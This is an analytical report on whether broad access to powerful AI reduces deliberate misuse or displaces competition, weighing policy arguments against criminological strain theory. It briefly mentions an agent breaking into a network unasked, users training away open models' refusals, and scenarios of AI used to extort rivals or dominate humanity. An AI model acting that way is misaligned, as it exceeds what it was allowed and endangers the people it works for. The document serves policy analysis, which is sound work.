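# Does wide access to powerful AI reduce misuse, or move competition elsewhere?

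## The question and the terms needed to judge it

AI systems that can write, program and carry out long tasks are now cheap and common, and people disagree about how this affects the amount of deliberate harm. Some hold that wide access to powerful AI reduces misuse because people who can use it to earn a living and protect their accounts have less reason to harm others and are harder to harm. Others reply that much harm comes from wanting to be ahead of other people, and that giving everyone the same tool leaves this motive in place, so competition only moves elsewhere. Most of the dispute is older than AI. Criminologists, social psychologists and economists have long argued about whether need, envy or opportunity makes people steal. The dispute now has practical consequences because AI companies, and lately governments, have to decide who gets which model.

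In a simple example, a fraudster, an honest job seeker and a small firm all receive the same powerful AI model on the same day.

The fraudster makes his money by sending companies false invoices. The model may make fraud less attractive to him, since with its help he could do paid bookkeeping or translation and perhaps earn as much. It also makes him better at fraud, because he can write a faultless invoice in a language he does not speak and send a thousand in the time he used to need for ten. The job seeker is one of a hundred applicants for a post in an accounts department. She can write a better application than she could last week, but so can the other applicants, and there is still only one post. The firm sells kitchen fittings and wants to outsell the shop across town. Its staff can use the model to check every invoice against their own orders before they pay, which prevents some of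 the fraud that the model makes easier. They could also use it to write two hundred false reviews of the rival shop.

That last possibility is a reason not to sort people into predators and victims beforehand. The job seeker, too, might invent a reference if she believes her rivals are inventing theirs. Whether harm rises or falls once all three have the model depends on their goals as much as their abilities.

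### Misuse and degrees of access

Misuse means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to harm others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines it almost the same way, but adds that the harm must go against the intent of the system's developer. That condition makes sense for a company trying to stop its customers from doing damage, but it would bias a judgment of wide access because it excludes cases where a company or government builds a model and uses it against its own rivals or citizens. A fair comparison has to include both kinds of misuse described in *Distribution*, part of an online textbook on AI safety: "bottom-up" misuse by members of the public, which becomes more likely as more people get access, and "top-down" misuse by officials and elites, which becomes more likely as fewer people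 control the technology.

Shah and colleagues classify harm that an AI agent does unasked as misalignment when the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and as a mistake when it causes the harm without knowing. If an agent breaks into a network nobody told it to enter, the damage may be serious, but no user wanted the break-in, so it isn't evidence about whether access changes what users want. The rest of this report leaves out such incidents.

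Wide access means that most people who want a capability can get it, through cheap services or downloadable models. It comes in degrees. When a company offers a model as a paid or free service, people use it over the internet while it stays on the company's computers, so the company can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. The price affects how many people can use it. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with the hardware can run and change it. Users can then train away the model's refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing the weights is not enough to make a model open source in the full sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open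 source requires.

Under trusted access, the narrowest arrangement, a developer releases a stronger or less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The current examples come from cybersecurity. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two tiers of access, Blue and Red, that OpenAI set up in August 2026 for approved users doing defensive work. In November OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that in the wrong hands it could supercharge cyberattacks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. A government may also take part in the checking. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported that in June OpenAI confined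 GPT-5.6 Sol to partners whom the US administration had approved. The company called this a temporary step towards broader release and said that such government vetting should not become the long-term default.

### Being better off and being ahead

A good deal of confusion in this dispute comes from mixing up absolute and relative advantage. Absolute advantage is how much a person has or can do, and relative advantage is how that compares with what others have or can do. With her new model, the job seeker can write a better application than she could last week, which is an absolute advantage, but she gains no relative advantage over ninety-nine rivals who have the model too. If the hundred applicants were equally matched before and AI improves all their applications equally, each still has a one in a hundred chance of getting the job.

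She wants a positional good, which is something whose value depends on having more of it than others, or whose supply cannot grow, such as first place or a job vacancy. Positional competition is effort spent on gaining such a place, where one person's gain is another's loss. If each of the hundred applicants now spends five more hours polishing their application, they spend five hundred hours in total, and the employer still hires one of them because the extra work cannot create a second vacancy. Some of that time may be useful, since better applications could help the employer choose better.

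Predation means gaining by taking from others through force, fraud or intrusion. It overlaps with misuse, but some misuse brings no material gain, such as using AI to torment a former partner, and some predation, such as pickpocketing, needs no AI. Positional competition need not involve either, and the hundred applicants with their extra five hours have wronged nobody. Their case fits fairly well into what Shah and colleagues call "structural risks", which are harms that arise among many parties and that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented.

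### Four ways in which access acts on harm

Wide access to AI can reduce need. Someone who steals because he sees no honest way to make a living has less reason to steal if AI opens one, as strain theory in criminology would predict. How much this reduces harm depends on how much harm comes from need.

Wide access can also change people's standing relative to one another, but the gaps between them could narrow or widen. A family that could never afford a tutor or a lawyer may get something close to both and feel less far behind. Or everyone may gain, but those who already had skill, money and contacts may gain most, leaving the people at the bottom better off than before but further behind. Whether being further behind makes anyone more likely to harm others is a factual question with a large literature of its own.

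Access to powerful AI can help both attackers and defenders, often through the same skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test on the Firefox browser. Firefox's programmers publish the fix for a security flaw before the update reaches users, and the fix reveals where the flaw was. Using GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, the researchers turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws sooner, and Shah and colleagues count rapid repair of critical infrastructure among the ways AI could harden society. Who benefits then depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders act first and on how quickly the fix reaches the people who need it.

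Need and standing affect motive, meaning what people want and how strongly. Attack and defence affect ability, meaning what people can do and what others can stop. The line between motive and ability is not always clear. A man who never bothered with fraud may start committing it once it takes an evening instead of a month, even though he wants money no more than before. This is best counted as a change in ability, because the fraud became quicker to commit. Counting it as a change in motive would wrongly suggest that access had made people greedier.

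A rough calculation shows why motive and ability should be kept separate. The number of victims is the number of people who try, times the attempts each one makes, times the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand fraudsters each send 100 false invoices a month and that firms pay one in a thousand. That makes 100 victims a month. Then everyone gets AI, and a fifth of the fraudsters find honest work and stop, as supporters of wide access predicted. The remaining 800 send 500 invoices each, or 400,000 in all. Firms check more carefully and pay only one in 2,000, which makes 200 victims. The harm doubles even though the hopeful claims about motive and defence are both true, because each remaining fraudster makes five times as many attempts.

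The answer reverses if one assumption changes. If AI lets each remaining fraudster send 200 invoices where he used to send 100, the same improvements leave 80 victims, fewer than at the start. So it isn't enough to show that access reduces need or that criminals find AI useful. We also need a rough idea of how large each effect is, and the later sections test the four effects in turn.

### How both sides can be right

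Wide access to powerful AI could both reduce misuse, meaning the deliberate harm people do with AI, and move competition elsewhere, meaning a change in where people put their effort. In the same town and the same year, theft might fall because fewer people are desperate and more have good defences, while people spend more hours trying to outrank each other. Economists who study positional goods would find that unsurprising, since only one person can be first even when everyone's basic needs are met.

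The two claims overlap when competition leads to misuse. Most of the hundred applicants will respond to their rivals' better letters by improving their own. A few may forge a certificate or have a stand-in take the online interview. This is fraud, and it takes the job from someone honest, but need may have little to do with it, since the forger may already have a decent job and want a grander one. Thefts could then fall by more than forgeries rise, leaving less misuse in total but of a different sort, done by different people to different victims. Forgeries could also rise by more than thefts fall. Hardly anyone denies that rivalry survives wide access, so a critic has to show that a good part of it ends in force, fraud or intrusion. A defender has to show what happens to crimes that come from rivalry, because a fall in crimes that come from need doesn't settle that.

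### How common and how cheap AI is in late 2026

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot and the most familiar AI service, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from 900 million in February. Somewhat over 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. So roughly eleven in twelve users have free access.

AI users are still a minority of the world. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people of working age used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap is widening. These figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's study. Microsoft puts the United States at 33%, but the polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 65% of American adults used a chatbot every week in May,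 about twice Microsoft's figure for the same quarter. A difference that large must come mostly from how the two count, which is a reason not to rely on any single number for how widespread AI is. On either figure, not everybody has the same tool yet, even in a rich country.

Prices are falling fast enough to bring wide access nearer. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games drops about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than eighteen months later. They caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in real use. Their figure also describes the price of a fixed level of ability, so the newest models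 can stay expensive while last year's level becomes nearly free, though that older level may be enough for both fraudsters and firms.

Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model matched the best publicly available closed model of 93 days earlier. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months before, though it warned that small models may do better on tests than in use. If these lags hold, trusted access works as a delay, giving defenders some months with a capability before anyone who wants it can download something similar.

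One early measurement from the United States bears on whether all this has already increased harm. Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and again in September 2026, after Anthropic had released its powerful model Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. Three months is a short time, and the model was offline for at least two weeks of June because Anthropic had withdrawn it to comply with a government order. The share would also have stayed flat if attack and defence had improved by about the same amount, or if neither had changed.

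## The arguments for and against wide access, and what each predicts

Most writers who argue for wide access are concerned with who will hold power, or whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Few discuss why people want to commit fraud or break into networks, so readers have to infer the claim that access weakens this motive from what these writers say about prosperity. Evidence for one of these arguments may not support the others. For example, if hospitals get better at blocking intruders, that doesn't show that fewer people are trying to break in.

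### Power in few hands

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by the chief executive of OpenAI, expresses the worry about power most plainly. Altman describes two possible futures. In one, a few companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and in the other people hold that power in a decentralised way. He thinks the second is much better and wants general AI in as many hands as possible. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, calls concentration of power "the greatest risk" in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026). In a July essay, *Two AI futures to choose from*, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who would restrict access. He argues that over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments.

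None of this implies that there will be less fraud. Naam grants that people will use AI maliciously, and he could accept that wide access doubles invoice fraud and still prefer it because a dictatorship would be much worse. So a rise in ordinary cybercrime would not refute him. When his interviewers asked what evidence would, he said he would change his preference if he really believed that a model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. That is a very demanding condition. It excludes a person using a model to kill a hundred thousand people, because that is far short of extinction and the model would not be acting by itself.

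The assumption that access disperses power is a more testable part of the argument. Altman's version is weak here because, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out, he doesn't propose a range of competing providers, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. A billion people with accounts at one company are each more capable than before, but the company can still raise the price, refuse a request or close an account. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an early essay against restricting models, had already warned that insiders with full access would have enormous advantages over people who only get a "safe" interface. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski gives a recent example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He says Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen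 a model's answers when users seemed to be training rival systems with it, and reversed course after researchers objected.

Naam's version is less vulnerable to this objection, because he wants several rival companies with closed models as well as open weights. It predicts that as independent suppliers multiply, the lead of the strongest few will shrink, and companies and officials will find it harder to use AI against everyone else. The prediction fails if billions of people use AI while the leaders pull further ahead, or if officials abuse AI just as much in countries with many suppliers as in countries with one.

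### Tools for defenders

Naam also argues that broad access is the best way to get security tools to the people who have to secure their own sites. Those people are scattered. A kitchen-fittings firm, for example, has no security department, and nobody will put it on a list of approved defenders.

Mark Zuckerberg makes the same case with a thought experiment in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto of August 2026. If one person had a superintelligent AI for cybersecurity, he could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use it to harden every system, and all of them would be safer than today. But this comparison leaves out the options between one holder and billions. Hardly anyone proposes giving such a model to a single person, and the companies that have restricted their cyber models released them first to approved defenders. Zuckerberg's own safety argument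 also depends on an unequal distribution that favours defenders. He writes that defenders must always have the greater share of power and resources, that they will have more computing power and in some cases better models, and that governments should see new models before training ends.

The most careful version comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its large effects to take decades, and they recommend resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), supports this with a precedent. For years programmers have had automatic tools, such as fuzzers, that find flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone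 could download them, including attackers, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The tools became a normal part of security work.

They acknowledge that such changes don't go smoothly. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk this time. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt it, but they concede that an attacker can use a model as soon as he downloads it. A hospital has to find the money, train its staff and test every change before it touches a system that patients depend on. So even if defenders win in the end, the argument predicts that harm will rise before it falls.

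This kind of prediction needs a deadline, even an arbitrary one such as two years, because otherwise its supporters can always say that losses will fall later. If losses among hospitals and small firms are still rising two years after they adopted the same tools as their attackers, that is strong evidence against the argument from defence.

Resilience is also separate from access. A hospital that repairs its software is safer whether or not the public has the model that found the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan connect the two by arguing that restriction cannot last, because open models are only months behind and a government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading would need ever more intrusive controls. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that holding a capability back makes the shock more sudden when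 it gets out.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, draws a slightly different lesson from the same facts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first system with a given dangerous skill may be very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to spend it building defences. She acknowledges that this could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts something like that, with AI starting to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years. Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how much time defenders need. If it lasts the six to seven months that Barry found for cyber skills, a hospital that takes eighteen months to rework its systems would be exposed for about a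 year.

Altman, too, can imagine periods in which OpenAI has "to trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which in effect admits that more access can sometimes mean less safety. He doesn't say how to tell when such a period has begun, so it is hard to hold the company to the principle.

### When everyone is armed

In *Balance of terror*, David Wroe (2026), a fellow at the Australian think tank ASPI, compares Zuckerberg's plan to the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. He asks the reader to imagine giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth in the hope that the good ones will shoot better. During the Cold War, strategists spent careers looking for a stable balance between two nuclear powers. Even if billions of armed parties could reach such a balance, there might be carnage on the way. Wroe adds that Zuckerberg exempts biological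 threats from his strategy, and that a strategy that needs an exemption for the most dangerous case can't be very reliable in the others. He also doesn't accept that the only alternative is control by a government and one or two companies, since elected governments can regulate access without monopolising it.

The comparison with guns fits some uses of AI well and others poorly. A gun protects its owner mainly by threatening the attacker, and the owner can still be shot. An AI that finds a flaw in a browser can also help fix it, and that attack then fails against anyone who has installed the fix. An engineered virus has no such quick fix, so the analogy fits much better. For biology, Zuckerberg himself mostly proposes remedies such as controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. These are sensible, but they don't protect people through a balance of power.

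*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post, gives a general form of Wroe's worry. Where attack beats defence, only the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, and that threat works less well as the number of actors grows. If each of N people independently has a probability p of launching an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and nobody can block an attack, the yearly chance is about 0.1% with a thousand people, 63% with a million, and practically certain with ten million.

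If prosperity halved everyone's wish to attack, invoice fraud would have about half as many victims, if nothing else changes. The benefit is much smaller for an attack that nobody can block. With a million holders, the yearly chance of at least one such attack falls from 63% to 39%, and with ten million it is still above 99%. So even if wide access does weaken people's motives, that is hardly any reason for optimism about rare catastrophic attacks, though it is one for common crimes.

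The same formula also shows the risk of leaving such a weapon to a few. If five governments or companies each have a 10% chance of abusing it, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. And p may well rise as N falls, because sole control is more tempting than shared control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss the dangers of both narrow and wide access. Their main subject is a trade-off in AI design. Training an AI to do what its users want makes it less likely to pursue goals of its own, but more useful to users with bad goals. Suppose an obedient AI were powerful enough to dominate humanity. If a few people controlled it, they could rule everyone else, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power. If many people each had one, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find it plausible that many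 humans would take control of humanity if they could do it securely. If so, the opportunity would give even people who aren't desperate a motive to do harm.

*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) sketches a way to spread powerful AI without a dangerous moment when somebody has far more of it than everyone else. First, everyone gets a personal AI that is smart but not superintelligent. Developers then build a slightly better one that isn't strong enough to defeat all the earlier ones combined, and give that to everyone too. They repeat this indefinitely. A developer who kept the newest version for himself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which he would lose.

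Dickens would rather pause AI development. He gives the gradual approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of solving the problem that whoever builds the strongest AI may keep it for themselves, and he doubts that it helps at all where attack is easier than defence. It would also need slow progress, a binding treaty, monitoring of chips and some way to shut down a cheater's data centres, which are much the same measures that a pause would need. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, another forum post, raises a similar difficulty. Preventing destruction in a world where everyone has superintelligent AI would seem to require surveilling everybody, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that the plan was meant to prevent.

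Dickens worries that even if powerful AI is successfully distributed, many strong AIs with different goals could fight wars, take revenge, or threaten terrible things and carry them out. An owner could also order his AI to extort a rival. If this is right, extortion and open conflict should grow with the number of strong parties. Nobody can test that prediction for superintelligence, but a weaker version, about gangs, companies and states using today's models, can be tested.

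### Prosperity and the wish to do harm

Altman's third principle is universal prosperity. He wants everyone to be able to have an excellent life, and he believes that people with easy-to-use AI and plenty of computing power will find new ways to create value. Zuckerberg makes more specific predictions. He expects that everyone will have a tutor with unlimited patience, many people will start businesses without raising money, and employment will grow over time. Neither man says that people who live like this will harm each other less, though many readers will infer it.

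Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. If he is right, a weak motive can limit harm even when people are able to cause it. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that people commit cybercrime for money, and cheap AI does not weaken that motive.

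A supporter of wide access could supply the missing claim by arguing that most people who steal or defraud would take an honest living if they could get one that was nearly as good. AI gives them skills that used to take years of training, and it most helps those who could never afford the training. Once they have a decent income, they also have more to lose if the police catch them. Some harm comes from grievances, and AI can help settle these too. For example, a tenant whose landlord has kept his deposit has less reason to slash the landlord's tyres if an AI lawyer can get the money back. Fewer people will then harm others, and defenders can concentrate on the few who still do.

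This is a respectable argument, but its weak point is that AI can also make people better at fraud. Suppose the fraudster could earn $2,000 a month as a bookkeeper but makes $3,000 from false invoices, and that he would pay $500 a month to remove the risk of prison. Fraud is then worth $2,500 a month to him, so he continues. If AI doubles what he could earn as a bookkeeper and doesn't help his fraud, he stops. But if it also doubles his income from fraud, fraud is worth $5,500 against $4,000 for honest work. Its advantage grows from $500 to $1,500, even though the higher bookkeeping income, by itself, weakens his motive for fraud.

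The claim can still hold if $4,000 covers his needs. The extra $1,500 may then matter less to him than the extra $500 did when he was behind on rent, and he may decide that stealing isn't worth the worry. So much depends on whether he was stealing to pay the rent or to buy a better car than his brother's.

The claim about motives also depends on whether the $4,000 ever arrives, and access alone may not bring that prosperity. If AI lets everyone do bookkeeping, firms may do their own and pay bookkeepers less, which would make the honest job less likely to tempt him away from fraud. Altman seems to see the difficulty, since he writes that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates.

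If the claim is true, crime for money should fall most among people whose honest earnings rise because of AI, and it should fall even where nobody has improved their defences. The relevant measure is the number of people who attempt such crimes rather than the number of victims.

### Equal gains and unchanged rank

Critics can accept this point about the rent and still object that it leaves out the car, because an improvement that everybody shares puts nobody ahead. If two brothers earn $2,000 and $4,000 a month, the poorer one will still earn less than his brother whether AI doubles both incomes or adds $2,000 to each. Doubling gives him what his brother used to earn, but widens the gap between them from $2,000 to $4,000. Adding $2,000 to each leaves the gap the same and raises his income from half of his brother's to two-thirds of it.

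If the poorer brother minds his rank, neither change helps him. If he minds the gap in dollars, the doubling makes things worse, and if he minds the proportion, the flat sum makes things better. "Equal gains" can mean either change, so a critic who says equal gains change nothing should say what people compare.

Some reasons to expect people to keep comparing themselves with others have nothing to do with envy. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post on the economics of advanced AI, notes that people value goods such as gold because of how other people value them, and predicts that AI will radically change what people value. This suggests that making today's goods abundant would not end desire, because people could come to prize whatever remained scarce. It does not go as far as saying that people want to outrank each other, since gold can be valuable to everyone at once.

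Zuckerberg's manifesto unintentionally provides better evidence for the critics. He writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", so some of the richest companies in history are competing for very short leads. His theory of safety also needs rivalry to continue, because he expects people with competing interests to check one another. He therefore can't also promise that access will end rivalry. Futurism, a technology news site, makes a related objection to his hope that AI will assist workers without replacing them. It argues that if one company keeps its AI from automating jobs, its competitors will let theirs do it.

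His example of the lawyers has the same gap. If both sides in a lawsuit have a superintelligent lawyer, the better case may win more often, which would be a gain in justice. But one side still loses, and each still has a reason to outspend the other, so fairer outcomes wouldn't necessarily make lawsuits cheaper.

Even if people keep competing for rank, this counts against wide access only if much of that competition leads them to prey on others. Someone who is poorer than his brother is far more likely to ask for a raise than to defraud anyone. People might also care less about rank once they are comfortable, or they might care more because they have fewer other worries.

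Critics may reply that comfortable rivals often prey on others. If so, wider access may reduce theft out of need, but it should not reduce forged certificates, false reviews and sabotage among people who are already well off. If these also fall in places where nobody has tightened the checks, the reply is wrong or greatly overstated.

### Evidence that would count against each argument

Each of these predictions needs a comparison with what would have happened without wider access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model's release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. It warns that small additions can add up over time, so a series of releases could do a lot of damage together even if each adds little risk. In the table, "wider access" means that more people have a capability than otherwise would.

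| Argument | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access disperses power (Naam, Altman) | As independent suppliers multiply, the lead of the strongest few shrinks, and officials and companies abuse AI less | Billions use AI while the leaders pull further ahead, or abuse is as common where there are many suppliers |
| Access helps defenders more than attackers (Naam, Meta) | Losses fall once defenders use the same tools, perhaps after an early rise | Losses among hospitals and small firms still climb two years after they adopted the tools |
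| Resilience works better than restriction (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Restriction buys only months, and capabilities that developers hold back cause sharper shocks when they spread | Restrictions hold for years, or defenders use the delay so well that no shock follows |
| Arming everyone arms the malicious (Wroe) | Serious attacks increase with the number of holders, most of all where nobody can block them | Strong models are free to download for years and serious attacks do not increase |
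| Many strong parties will fight (Dickens) | Extortion and open conflict grow as more parties hold strong AI | The number of strong parties grows for years without more extortion or conflict |
| Prosperity weakens the wish to do harm (implicit in Altman and Meta) | Fewer people attempt crime for money where AI raises honest earnings, even with unchanged defences | Honest earnings rise and as many people try as before, or most offenders were never in need |
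| Equal gains leave rank unchanged (the critics' reply) | Fraud and sabotage among comfortable rivals persist or grow, even if theft out of need falls | They fall along with theft, although nobody has tightened the checks |

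## Whether blocked opportunity drives the harm

In debates over strain theory, criminologists have argued since the 1930s about whether most offenders would earn an honest living if they could. Strain is the pressure on people who have learned to want success but lack legitimate ways to reach it.

### Shared goals and unequal means

The theory goes back to *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton distinguished between the goals a society teaches its members to pursue and the means it considers acceptable. When a society stresses the goals far more than the rules, people tend to choose whatever works, as when a wrestler secretly injures his opponent or a poker player deals himself four aces. Merton thought Americans had come to pursue wealth this way. Money is a convenient sign of success because it buys the same things however its owner got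 it, and neighbours in a big city don't know where it came from. Merton called the resulting condition, in which rules lose their hold on people, anomie.

Merton then asked who feels the pressure most, and used the example of the near north side of Chicago, where organised vice flourished. Almost the only legal work open to people there was manual labour, which was badly paid and looked down on by other Americans. They had absorbed the same ambition as everybody else, and vice paid far better. Merton considered turning to vice a normal response, and he described the gangster Al Capone as a triumph of "amoral intelligence" over the failure that would have come from following the rules.

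Crime is only one of five responses that Merton distinguished. He called it "innovation", a misleading word, since it covers ordinary theft and fraud.

| Response | Goal of success | Approved means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts | A clerk studies at night to qualify for a better job |
| Innovation | Accepts | Rejects | A labourer with no prospects joins a gambling racket |
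| Ritualism | Gives up | Accepts | An official follows every procedure long after he has stopped hoping for promotion |
| Retreatism | Gives up | Gives up | An addict or a vagrant drops out altogether |
| Rebellion | Replaces | Replaces | A revolutionary works for a society that rewards something other than wealth |

Merton thought conformity was the most common response in every society, though the same person could respond differently in different parts of life. He explained the other responses partly by upbringing. Someone who has absorbed the ambition but not the rules will turn to crime when his way is blocked, while someone who has absorbed the rules thoroughly will keep obeying them and lower his hopes. So Merton never expected most frustrated people to become criminals. An AI model that opens legitimate careers might therefore help many people who would otherwise have lowered their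 hopes, but few who would otherwise have turned to crime.

Merton also did not think that poverty causes much crime by itself, or even when combined with limited opportunity. A caste society closes off far more careers than the United States did, and poverty was less closely correlated with crime in southeastern Europe than in America, although Merton thought the chances of rising were probably worse there. He thought that poverty and limited opportunity produce a lot of crime when they are combined with a goal that everyone is supposed to share. He also quoted the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who had observed that crime did not decrease as the economy improved in the later nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. One historical trend has too many causes to prove much, but this one is some evidence against expecting growth alone to reduce crime.

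Late in the paper, Merton wrote that such a society presses its members towards "outdoing one's competitors". This is hard to reconcile with the Chicago example, because a respectable income is an absolute advantage, while outdoing competitors is a relative one.

### Two opposite predictions

Merton's theory therefore supports both sides of the dispute about wide access, depending on what people count as success.

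Suppose first that success means a decent income from respected work. If the labourer can use AI to learn accounting, or to run a small business without hiring staff, the pressure on him falls. In Merton's account of Chicago, however, the new income has to compete with what vice pays, so a small rise above a labourer's wage may change little. The work also has to carry some prestige, because part of the pressure came from contempt for manual labour. Slightly better-paid work that people still despised would therefore relieve less of the pressure than the rise in income suggests.

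If success means rank, the prediction is different, because gains that everyone shares leave this kind of strain in place.

Strain can grow even while opportunity grows, if hopes rise faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten out of a hundred young people in a town expect a professional career and eight of them get one, which leaves two disappointed. Then AI tutors arrive, along with a lot of talk about what anyone can now achieve. Sixty now expect a professional career and thirty of them get one, which leaves thirty disappointed. Most people would rightly prefer this outcome, since twenty-two more young people have the careers they wanted, but on Merton's theory the town may have more crime than before. On the same theory, a manifesto that promises everyone a thriving business makes the problem slightly worse, because it raises hopes.

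In 1995, Merton also warned that when opportunities in a society expand, they may not expand equally for people in different positions, and that people do not always use the opportunities they have (quoted in Marwah and Deflem, *Revisiting Merton*, 2006). The number of people with an AI account is therefore a poor measure of strain. A better measure would be how many people with poor prospects found customers or jobs through AI that they would not otherwise have found.

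### Illegal openings

Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, who wrote about delinquent gangs, noticed that Merton had considered only legal opportunities. Merton seemed to assume that anyone who gave up on honest work could simply take up crime. Cloward replied that access to illegitimate means also varies from person to person, because criminals have to learn their trade and be accepted by other criminals. According to the lecture notes *Differential Opportunity*, amateurs who try professional theft soon land in jail.

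In their 1960 book, Cloward and Ohlin used this to explain why frustrated young people in different neighbourhoods do different things. They described three kinds of gang culture, which are outlined in course notes titled *Cloward and Ohlin*. Young people can learn to steal for profit where experienced criminals are established, and are more likely to fight for status where there is no one to teach them. Those who fail at both legal and illegal careers may withdraw into drugs. Marwah and Deflem report that Merton accepted the point about illegal openings as a necessary addition to his theory.

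A model that can teach accounting can also teach a good deal of fraud, which is a serious problem for the hopeful view of AI. Suppose that 300 people in a city are willing to commit invoice fraud, but only 60 know how. AI then leads half of the 300 into honest work and teaches the other 150 whatever they lack. The number of fraudsters rises from 60 to 150, even though the number of willing people has halved. If 240 had known how from the start, the same change would have reduced the number of fraudsters from 240 to 150. So the result depends on how scarce criminal skill was before AI arrived. People could already learn to shoplift without a model, but writing convincing letters in a foreign language or breaking into a company's network was much harder. Wide access is most likely to bring new offenders into crimes that require skills like these.

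The figure of 150 is probably too high, though, because Cloward had more than skill in mind. A newcomer to fraud may also need someone to move the stolen money and someone to vouch for him to other criminals. Even if a model explains what a money launderer does, the newcomer still has to find one who will trust him.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for people who already have the skills. A capable programmer in a town where no company will hire him can already write malicious software, so a model adds less to his criminal ability than to a beginner's. It might improve his legal prospects a lot if it helps him find clients abroad and write to them in good English. Wide access could well reduce his temptation to commit crimes, unless the clients start using AI to do the programming themselves. Cloward and Ohlin's theory therefore predicts fewer crimes by skilled people who lacked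 work and more by people who lacked the skills. Counting only the total number of cyberattacks would hide both changes.

A fair test would follow programmers with similar skills in places where legal work opened up at different times, and record who went into crime and who left it. Most direct tests of strain theory have been about juvenile delinquency, according to Marwah and Deflem, so they are weak evidence of what an unemployed adult with a marketable skill will do.

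### Anger and unfair treatment

By the 1980s many criminologists had lost faith in Merton's version. Agnew (1992), in *Foundation for a General Strain Theory of Crime and Delinquency*, revived the idea by widening it beyond money and careers. Agnew argued that strain comes from any relationship in which others do not treat a person as he wants them to, and that it takes three forms. He may fail to reach something he values, such as good marks or popularity at school. He may lose something he has, such as a girlfriend or a job. Or he may face something painful he cannot easily escape, such as abuse at home. Expecting any of these can also cause strain.

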